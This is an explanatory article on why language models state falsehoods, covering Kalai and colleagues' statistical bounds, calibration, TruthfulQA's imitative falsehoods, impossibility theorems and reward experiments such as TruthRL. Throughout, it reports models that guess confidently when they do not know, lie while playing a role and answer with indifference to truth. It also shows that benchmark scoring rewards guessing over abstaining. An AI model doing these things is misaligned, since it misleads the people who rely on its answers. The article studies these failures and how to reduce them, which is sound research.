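# Why language models assert falsehoods: internal make-up, training objective or deployment context

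## What counts as a model asserting a falsehood, and what could cause it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of their output is true, but some is false, and the false parts often read exactly like the true ones. Researchers disagree about where to look for the cause. Some point to what training rewards, some to tendencies in the trained network, and some to the prompt and setting in which a person uses the model.

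Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. By contrast, any current assistant asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", however the question is worded.

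### From training text to an answer

Training begins with pretraining. Developers give the network the opening of a passage, and it predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). They then adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, so that the token that came next in the passage would get a higher probability next time. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a low one. This step does not check whether the passage is true. The result is called a base model.

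Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. It made several finished models from the resulting base model by fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a reward makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the reasoning model with 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

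The weights stay fixed when someone types a question. The network reads the text so far and scores every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate rule, the decoder, then picks one token, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. The decoder may take the token with the highest score or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the network scores the vocabulary again.

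A falsehood can come from how the decoder picks an answer or from the scores themselves. If "Paris" has a probability of 98 percent, a decoder that samples in proportion to probability will still pick a false answer with a very low score about once in fifty runs. In the birthday example, the problem is the scores. If the probability is spread thinly over most of the calendar, even the top-scoring date is almost certainly wrong.

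### Belief and assertion

We sort people's falsehoods by comparing what they say with what they believe. On the usual philosophical view, to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief. Nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences of this kind to test models. Whether a language model can vouch for anything is disputed. One objection is that assertion requires intentions, which models lack. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that we can call the output "quasi-assertion" and still ask whether hearers gain knowledge from it in the ordinary way.

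Experimenters mostly avoid the dispute by using a working definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the plainest one, borrowed from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turn this into a procedure for their test of honesty under pressure. They ask the model about the same matter three times in neutral words, and add two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no. If the answers agree, such as "Paris" every time, that answer counts as the model's belief. If they conflict, such as three different dates for one birthday, or if the model says it doesn't know, it counts as having no belief on the matter.

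This test would record a false answer as a belief if post-training had trained the model to give that answer to every form of a question, whatever else the network represented about the matter. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the network for a representation of truth. They say it should be fairly accurate, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and help produce the output. They treat each standard as a matter of degree.

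Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also treat belief as a matter of degree, but they use only models' outputs. They asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, so the concept of belief seems more useful for describing strong models than weak ones. In all three fields, though, the prompt supplied the evidence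 to be judged, whereas a model asked for someone's birthday has to recall it from memory.

### Four ways to say something false

A notion of belief lets us distinguish falsehoods that look the same in a model's output. Suppose a widely copied web page gives the wrong date for our obscure person. A model that has learned the error will give the same wrong date however the question is worded. This error comes from a false belief, which the model's statement accurately reflects.

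The three dates from DeepSeek-V3 look different. There was no settled answer to report, and the model produced a specific date anyway, although the prompt had invited it to abstain. This is a guess made in ignorance, and it is what people most often have in mind when they speak of a hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. (Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods in general, so their "hallucinations" include some false beliefs.)

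A statement can also be made with indifference to truth. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who contrasted the liar, who must keep track of the truth in order to hide it, with the bullshitter, who does not care how things are. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn it into a measurement. Picture a shopping assistant that tells customers a phone supports 5G whether the product sheet in its prompt lists "yes", "no" or nothing at all. For a set of statements, Liang and colleagues record the probability *p* that the model gives to each one in a multiple-choice question, and whether the model claims it as true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their index is

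BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

where *r* is the correlation between the two. If claims follow beliefs, *r* is near +1 and the index near 0. If claims run systematically against beliefs, *r* is near −1 and the index is again near 0, which is as it should be, since a consistent liar is far from indifferent. An index near 1 means that the claims have come loose from the beliefs.

The index describes a body of statements and cannot classify a single one. This limit affects the hardest distinction to draw, between guessing and indifference. When a model has no belief about a birthday, its answer can't depend on one, so a careful guesser and an indifferent talker will both produce a date. They differ only on questions where the model does have a belief. A guesser that believes the answer is Paris still says "Paris", while an indifferent talker says whatever suits, for instance "Lyon" to a user who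 seems to hope for that answer.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), on its reading of Frankfurt, instead counts any system whose reward function does not depend on truth as bullshitting. Because this makes the training objective part of the definition, it would settle by definition a causal question that should be settled by experiment. The version that compares claims with beliefs is therefore more useful here.

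A lie is a statement that contradicts the model's own consistent answer, made where the hearer is meant to believe it. If a model answers "Paris" whenever it is asked neutrally for the capital of France, but tells a customer that the capital is Lyon while acting as a travel agent, it has lied in this operational sense. The condition about the hearer excludes fiction and recitation. A pupil who reads "It is raining" off a worksheet isn't asserting that it is raining, and a model that writes dialogue for a confused character in a play isn't asserting what the character says. Ren and colleagues write an intention to mislead into the scenario rather than trying to detect one, so that anyone relying on the output would be misled. They then check only whether the model's statement differs from its belief.

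### Three accounts of the cause

The argument that the training objective causes falsehoods is statistical. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on error-free text would still produce errors, because a stranger's name doesn't indicate which of 365 dates is their birthday. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but fail at the pretraining task. Later training could in principle fix this, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The argument makes no assumption about the kind of network. In its strongest form, it holds that any system that does well on these objectives will be pushed towards stating falsehoods, and that changing the system's internal make-up would not remove that pressure.

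Defenders of the internal make-up explanation reply that an objective determines what training pushes for but not how the network achieves it. Herrmann and Levinstein reject some sceptics' argument that a model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. They say this mistakenly infers how a system works from its goal, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and humans still track the truth about many things. Two networks might predict text equally well while only one carried an internal signal of what it does and does not know. Weights are all that training leaves in the network, so any tendency to state falsehoods that a model brings to a new conversation must be in them, and it may appear in situations that no reward covered.

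The third account starts from the fact that the same network gives true answers in some settings and false ones in others. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a taxonomy of what claims about deception have to prove, compares a model in an assigned role to a person who reads out a misleading script on instruction. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. In its strongest form, the account is that once developers have frozen the weights, every difference between a true and a false answer to the same question comes from the deployment context, which includes the system prompt, the user's words, the assigned role and the decoder with its random draws. A user or a company that builds on a finished model can change only this context.

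### One chain

All three accounts can be true at once because they describe different stages of the same process. The training data and objective shape the weights. The weights and the text in the context together determine the token scores. The decoder uses these scores to pick a token, which is added to the text and helps determine the next scores.

Philosophers of causation have a term for what happens in such a chain. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), C screens off A from E when P(E | A and C) = P(E | C): once C is given, learning about A does nothing to the probability of E. The encyclopedia's example is infection. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by way of HIV, so among people who already have the virus, how they caught it should make no difference to whether they develop the disease. For a language model the equation reads

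P(output | weights, context, training history) = P(output | weights, context).

Suppose two files contain identical weights, but one came from a year of training and the other came by chance from a random number generator. Given the same text and decoder, they would produce false birthdays at the same rate. Hydari and Iqbal add that fixing the state of the decoder's random number generator and the numerical environment fully determines the output. The environment matters because rounding, or other requests the server is handling at the same time, can shift the scores slightly. Training history still has no effect on the output except through the weights.

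A distal cause is still a cause when a nearer one screens it off. Unprotected sex is a cause of AIDS even though it acts through HIV infection, and a training objective that rewards guessing is a cause of guesses even though it acts through the model's internal make-up. The make-up and the objective are therefore not competing explanations. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies to AI the four questions that Niko Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour, which include how a behaviour develops and what mechanism produces it. Answering one of these leaves the other open. Deployment context differs because it acts jointly with the weights. A prompt that leads one model to invent dates may lead another to abstain, in which case no fixed share of the error can be attributed to the prompt or to the weights.

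Two empirical questions remain. The first is how much changing each factor, with the others held fixed, would change the rate of falsehoods. Olmo 3 shows how researchers might test this for training, since Ettinger and colleagues derived several finished models from one base model and released the data for every stage. The second question is how well one factor predicts another. If researchers could interpret a model's complete weights, its training history would tell them nothing more about its behavior, but nobody can do this. Researchers have only summaries, such as a reading from an internal signal or a score for how readily the model flatters. Summaries leave things out, so knowing the training objective may still improve predictions of what the model will do, and researchers can measure by how much.

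Both questions concern propensity, which here means the rate at which a model makes false statements of a given kind under stated conditions, including the questions, prompt and decoder used. Ren and colleagues distinguish it from capability, which is what a model is able to do. A model that can name the capital of France can also name the wrong city, and we can't infer from either ability how often it will. The rate also depends on the denominator. If a model is asked for a hundred obscure birthdays, abstains on ninety and gets nine of the other ten wrong, it states a falsehood on 9 percent of the questions and in 90 percent of its answers.

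## Does next-token prediction alone lead to false statements?

A model trained on false text will repeat some of it, so we have to assume that the training text is entirely true to see what the objective does by itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as the final version of the preprint with the three wrong birthdays. They prove a minimum error rate for models trained on such text.

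### The "is it valid?" quiz

The proof compares generating valid text with recognising it. It splits a finite set of plausible texts into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April" might be in V and "Mia Holdner's birthday is 2 April" in E. "I don't know Mia Holdner's birthday" is also in V, since abstaining states nothing false. The probability of a text *x* is *p*(*x*) in the training data and *q*(*x*) in the trained model's output. The proof assumes the training data contain no errors, so *p*(*x*) is zero for every text in E. The model's error rate, err, is the sum of *q*(*x*) over all texts in E, which is the share of its output that is false.

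Now set a quiz. Toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from the training distribution. On tails, pick one of the errors at random, all equally likely. The question is always "Is it valid?" We can use any language model to answer, even though nobody trained it for the quiz: look up *q*(*x*) and answer "valid" if it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The cutoff makes sense because 1/|E| is how often a random pick from E lands on any particular error. Call the share of wrong answers err_iiv, for "is it valid". Theorem 1 is then

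err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If T is the set of texts above the cutoff, the last term, δ = |*q*(T) − *p*(T)|, is the gap between the model's total probability for T and the share of T in the training data. If T makes up 80 percent of the data and the model produces texts from T 80 percent of the time, δ is 0.

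One of the two ways to get a quiz question wrong is to accept a false text, which happens when the model gives that text more than the cutoff probability of 1/|E|. The text appears in the quiz with only half the cutoff probability, because the coin must land tails before a false text is drawn. Every accepted false text therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other way to get a quiz answer wrong is to reject a valid text. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 20 percent of the training data, and so 10 percent of the quiz. If δ is 0, the model must also place 20 percent of its probability on texts below the cutoff. Very little of this can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 20 percent goes to errors, which is again about twice the quiz error.

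We can check this in a small invented world. The training data consist of the birthdays of 95 people, each making up 1 percent of the data, and "I don't know", which makes up the other 5 percent. A model has seen the birthdays of 75 people, and it gives those statements and "I don't know" the right probabilities. It spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over the other 20 people and all 365 dates for each. The classifier rejects the 20 true statements about these people, which makes err_iiv 0.10. With 96 valid texts and 34,580 errors, |V|/|E| is about 0.003, and δ is 0. By the theorem, err is at least 0.197. Its actual value is 0.199, because one in 365 of the model's guesses about the 20 people is right.

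In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language. The proof also doesn't depend on producing text one token at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

In the invented world we knew which birthdays the model had missed. Nobody has such a list for real training data, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing. If we remove one example from a large sample, the remaining examples lack its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose fact appears once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next example will contain a new fact. We have to count facts rather than wordings. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes this explicit for an earlier version of the theorem, which treats two paraphrases as a single statement.

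Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the answer to any other question. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies. For birthdays it is 364.

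The resulting rule of thumb is that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. With 100 million examples and δ at 0, the exact formula gives a minimum of 18 percent. With a million examples the minimum is less than 8 percent, and with ten thousand there is none, so the rule applies to very large collections of text. The birthdays seen once are used to estimate how many others are missing from the data, and the errors don't have to fall on them, because a large model may have memorised them.

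The formula sets no minimum error rate for capital cities, because nearly all of them appear many times in the data and their singleton rate is about zero. Models do rarely get them wrong. A calibrated model can also get close to the formula's minimum, since Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient procedure that produces one with an error rate of about sr. They add that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration.

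Some errors do not fit this pattern. Models have been notorious for inventing book and article references, even though real references usually appear in several places, such as a publisher's site or an author's home page. Kalai and colleagues suspect the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. They use the trigram model, an old type of model, to show how large such errors can be. It predicts each word from the previous two, so after "She lost it and was completely out of" it has no information to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If prompts with "he" and "she" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen.

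In a modern example from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. The task is hard partly because the network receives tokens, which are chunks such as "EEP", instead of individual letters. The quiz error in Theorem 1 can thus be high because the data lack a fact or because the network is bad at representing it. In the second case, the model's internal make-up is a large part of the cause.

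### Models that never err

A model that answers everything with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, explain why this model is not a counterexample. In our invented world, "I don't know" makes up 0.05 of the training data. The model gives it a probability of 1, so the quiz classifier accepts this text and rejects everything else. Valid material makes up half of the quiz, and the classifier wrongly rejects 0.95 of it, so err_iiv is 0.475. δ is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Twice 0.475 minus 0.95 is zero, and subtracting |V|/|E| puts the minimum just below zero.

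A more useful model would give the 75 birthdays it has seen and abstain on the other 20. Its answer would be "I don't know" 25 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in the data, and because of this gap the minimum would not apply to it either.

| Model in the invented world | 2·err_iiv | δ | Minimum from Theorem 1 | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 75 birthdays, guesses the other 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
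| Knows 75 birthdays, abstains on the other 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none | 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.95 | 0.95 | none | 0 |
| Knows all 95 birthdays | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

So the theorem holds for every model, but it implies errors only for models that stay close to calibrated on the training text and cannot tell some valid texts from errors. The second row shows how we would like an assistant to behave, and that behavior is miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing in the *Nature* article that aligned models should be poorly calibrated. Calibration also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A model that matches the data says "I don't know" as often as the data contain it, which may differ from how often the model doesn't know the answer.

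### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy. The loss for each text *x* in the data is −log *q*(*x*), where *q*(*x*) is the probability the model gives that text. The loss is small when this probability is high and grows without limit as it approaches zero. A model that always abstains therefore has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to texts that occur in the data.

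Smaller departures from calibration also increase the loss. Suppose the texts in T make up 80 percent of the data, but the model assigns them 90 percent of its probability. If we multiply the probability of each text in T by 1 + α and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the loss changes with α at a rate of *q*(T) − *p*(T) at α = 0. This rate is 0.1 here, so a slightly negative α reduces the loss. The absolute value of the rate is δ. As long as δ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss, so a network flexible enough to make it should end up with a small δ.

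Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning to the meaning of answers. They ask a model the same question many times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If a model were 70 percent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them, it could lower its loss by giving its most common answer less probability whenever its confidence was 70 percent. To do this, the network would need some internal estimate, before it settled on the wording, of how likely it was to give an answer that means Paris. The researchers fully prove only one of the three steps in their argument, but they also tested the argument on models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights and on four sets of questions. Base models were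 reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-trained models were not reliably well calibrated with any style of answer.

This notion of calibration compares confidence with accuracy, whereas δ compares total probabilities at a single cutoff, so the experiment supports the premise of Theorem 1 without measuring it directly. OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are also consistent with that premise. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which trains it to increase a reward rather than minimise cross-entropy. The model therefore no longer has to match the probabilities of the training text. It can learn to abstain on unknown birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't eliminate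 hallucinations. But it can also become overconfident, so losing calibration is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding errors on facts that a model can't learn.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026) gives a popular version of the training argument. He compares the model to a pupil who fills in every blank on an exam. A pupil who knows nothing about the cotton gin could write that Thomas Edison invented it, and would have a small chance of a point. Most people would be too embarrassed to make up a whole essay this way, but a model has no shame, and over trillions of tokens even wild guesses sometimes succeed. In his view, models guess by default, and they sometimes refrain because companies later train them to.

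The comparison explains well why models rarely abstain, but Alexander also writes that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, which is incorrect for pretraining. When a passage gives a stranger's date of birth, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 (using natural logarithms). If it puts 90 percent on one date picked at random, its average loss rises to about 8.2. If it puts 95 percent on "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates, its loss is about 8.9, because the passage names a date. Cross-entropy thus rewards an even spread over the dates and penalises the confident guess and the abstention. The spread becomes a definite false statement only when the decoder picks a date from it. Alexander's comparison with a pupil better describes a model tested on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

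### Giving up calibration

Training a model that isn't calibrated is not enough to avoid errors, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that are absent from its training data. A model that only recites its training data doesn't innovate, and it never errs if the data are true. For all other models, they assume that true statements are rare among possible statements and that the training data offer no clue as to which unseen statements are true. If at most a thousand of a million unseen statements are true, then on average at least 99.9 percent of the new statements a model makes will be false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data won't change this as long as the model keeps making new statements and the data offer no clue as to which are true.

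The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays, since knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to multiply can state many true products it has never seen. In the framework that Das and Srivastava use, a fact is any statement that can occur in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

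Their experiment also used much simpler models than a modern assistant, word-sequence models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. They asked people and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely followed the share that was new. But a text that couldn't be a review is usually garbled, which isn't the same as being false. Their interpretation of the theorem is more useful. They see hallucination as the result of a model saying new things without feedback on whether they are true, and next-token prediction gives no such feedback.

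### False text in the training data

Real training data contain many falsehoods, but their effect can be separated from that of the objective. A model that perfectly fitted text free of falsehoods would make no errors, so any errors a model makes after training on such text come from what it has failed to learn. If a tenth of the statements on some subject are false, a perfectly fitted model will make false statements on that subject a tenth of the time. A better fit therefore removes errors caused by incomplete learning but not those reproduced from the data.

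*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of false answers. Some occur because the model has not learned a task well enough. GPT-3, for example, answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Others, which the paper calls imitative falsehoods, have a high probability in the training data. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

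TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

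The scoring may explain part of this, since "No comment" counted as truthful and the larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. Lin and colleagues had also thrown out questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining ones might have exploited some quirk of its larger version. However, GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, even though they had not filtered the questions against it. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. This is good evidence that the larger models had learned the misconceptions along with everything else, though Lin and colleagues grant that they couldn't rule out every other weakness.

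The finding that larger models do worse is now out of date. Lin and colleagues expected larger size to help little and other training objectives to help more. In an appendix, they report better scores for newer models trained with such methods, though still far below the human score. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites later work in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The reversal fits the idea that the objective matters, because it came with training that did more than imitate text.

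Imitative falsehoods require both training text that contains the falsehood and an objective that rewards likely text. For example, the text supplies the superstition about mirrors, and the objective trains the model to repeat it. Removing the superstition would stop the model from learning it from that data, but the model could still make up a stranger's birthday.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

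*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no language model can be free of hallucinations. It defines a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the correct answer to every input, then shows that no model can learn every such function. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger version of the result, that there is a set of correct answers on which every possible language model fails for infinitely many inputs.

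The proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard tool in the theory of computation. To sketch one, we put all possible language models in a numbered list and all possible questions in another. For the first question, we count any answer as correct except the one the first model gives. For the second, we rule out the answers of the first two models, and so on. The seventh model is then wrong on the seventh question and on every question after it. Each question rules out only finitely many answers, so a correct one always remains. The argument doesn't depend on the training data or the network, so it also covers models that nobody has built yet.

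Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it explains any failure we see in practice. An infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, for example, but hardly anyone asks them. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as we like. They conclude that when an actual model hallucinates often, its data or its algorithm is to blame. But "enough" data may be an enormous amount. Because they assume no pattern in the correct answers, the data would have to cover nearly every question that people are likely to ask, which is the same problem as with the unseen birthdays.

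Other impossibility claims start from different premises. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers its own theorem, describes an earlier argument that reduces detecting hallucinations to the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can do this in every case. The paper objects that the argument is really about the impossibility of checking every fact in real time. We can't infer from a limit on checking how often a model will say something false.

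Kalai and colleagues take the opposite position from Xu and colleagues. In the *Nature* article they describe hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation, not an inherent deficiency of language models. Their preprint gives a simple example of a system that never hallucinates. The program uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

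The two sides define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct function gives an answer, so under their definition the database program hallucinates on almost every question. Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, so under their definition the program never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues' definition is the relevant one for explaining why models assert falsehoods, and it makes hallucination avoidable.

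However, Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical findings that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database program is at one extreme of this trade-off. A pretrained model is near the other, because cross-entropy penalises it for every kind of text it leaves out.

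## What do the rewards used after pretraining change?

After pretraining, developers can choose what to reward a model for, such as answering correctly, admitting ignorance or winning customers' approval. Their choice changes which false statements are rewarded.

### When guessing pays

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, even a wild guess at a birthday beats abstaining. Now suppose each wrong answer costs L points. A guess that has a probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − L(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the zero points for abstaining only if

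*p* > L/(1 + L).

If the penalty L for a wrong answer is 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 percent when L is 3 and to 90 percent when L is 9. Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* article that a test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining.

Even a tiny penalty for errors discourages guesses that are very unlikely to be right. A blind guess at a birthday lowers the expected score once the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point. A blind guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so the penalty has to exceed one point to discourage it.

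Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority have no penalty for wrong answers. In a blog post for OpenAI, they show the effect using two of the company's models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Share of SimpleQA questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

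o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, with two more right answers per hundred questions, but it also gives 49 more wrong ones. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of one point, both models would score below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. According to the *Nature* article, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini when the question includes the scoring rule, so its lower accuracy doesn't mean that it knows less.

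Benchmark scores affect a model's weights only indirectly, through developers who use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. To show how this could hold back a remedy for hallucination, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. A model's share of wrong answers is its score without a penalty minus its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

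| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a team that judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. This shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how often developers have acted on it.

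### Changing only the reward for abstaining

To find out what a reward does to a model, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained the same model with two different rewards. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Both versions used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They differed only in the reward for abstaining, which was −1 in the "binary" version and 0 in the "ternary" version.

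The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with each other. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. We can work out the advantages for some invented groups of eight answers.

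| Group | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | Ternary | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 correct, 3 abstentions, 4 wrong | Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 3 abstentions, 4 wrong | Ternary | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 4 correct, 3 abstentions, 1 wrong | Binary | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 correct, 3 abstentions, 1 wrong | Ternary | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

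Under the binary reward, an abstention has the same advantage as an error, which is negative if any answer in the group is correct and zero otherwise. Under the ternary reward, an abstention has a positive advantage if wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and a negative advantage if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. This is the 50 percent threshold for a penalty of 1, which the algorithm applies to each question separately.

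Wei and colleagues trained the model on questions from one benchmark and tested it on that benchmark and three others. These are the averages when the model had to answer from memory. The remaining responses were abstentions.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Trained with binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
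| Trained with ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but the share of wrong answers rose by 10.2 points. The ternary reward cut errors by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. Per hundred questions, it produced 5.7 fewer correct answers than the binary reward and 42.8 fewer wrong ones. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When only prompted, it got 22.7 percent of questions right and 61.4 percent wrong. After training with the binary reward, it got 28.6 percent right and 70.6 percent wrong. With the ternary reward instead, it got 18.6 percent right and 12.9 percent wrong.

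This is the clearest evidence in this section that the training objective causes false statements. The starting weights, algorithm and training questions were the same, so the difference in error rate must come from the reward.

A model could also reduce its errors by abstaining at random, but it would lose correct answers at the same rate. The ternary version was much better at choosing when to abstain than a version that learned from examples when to abstain. To make the examples, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned Llama on the results. That version abstained on 46.6 percent of questions, almost as often as the ternary one, but it got only 19.9 percent right, compared with 31.0 percent for the ternary version.

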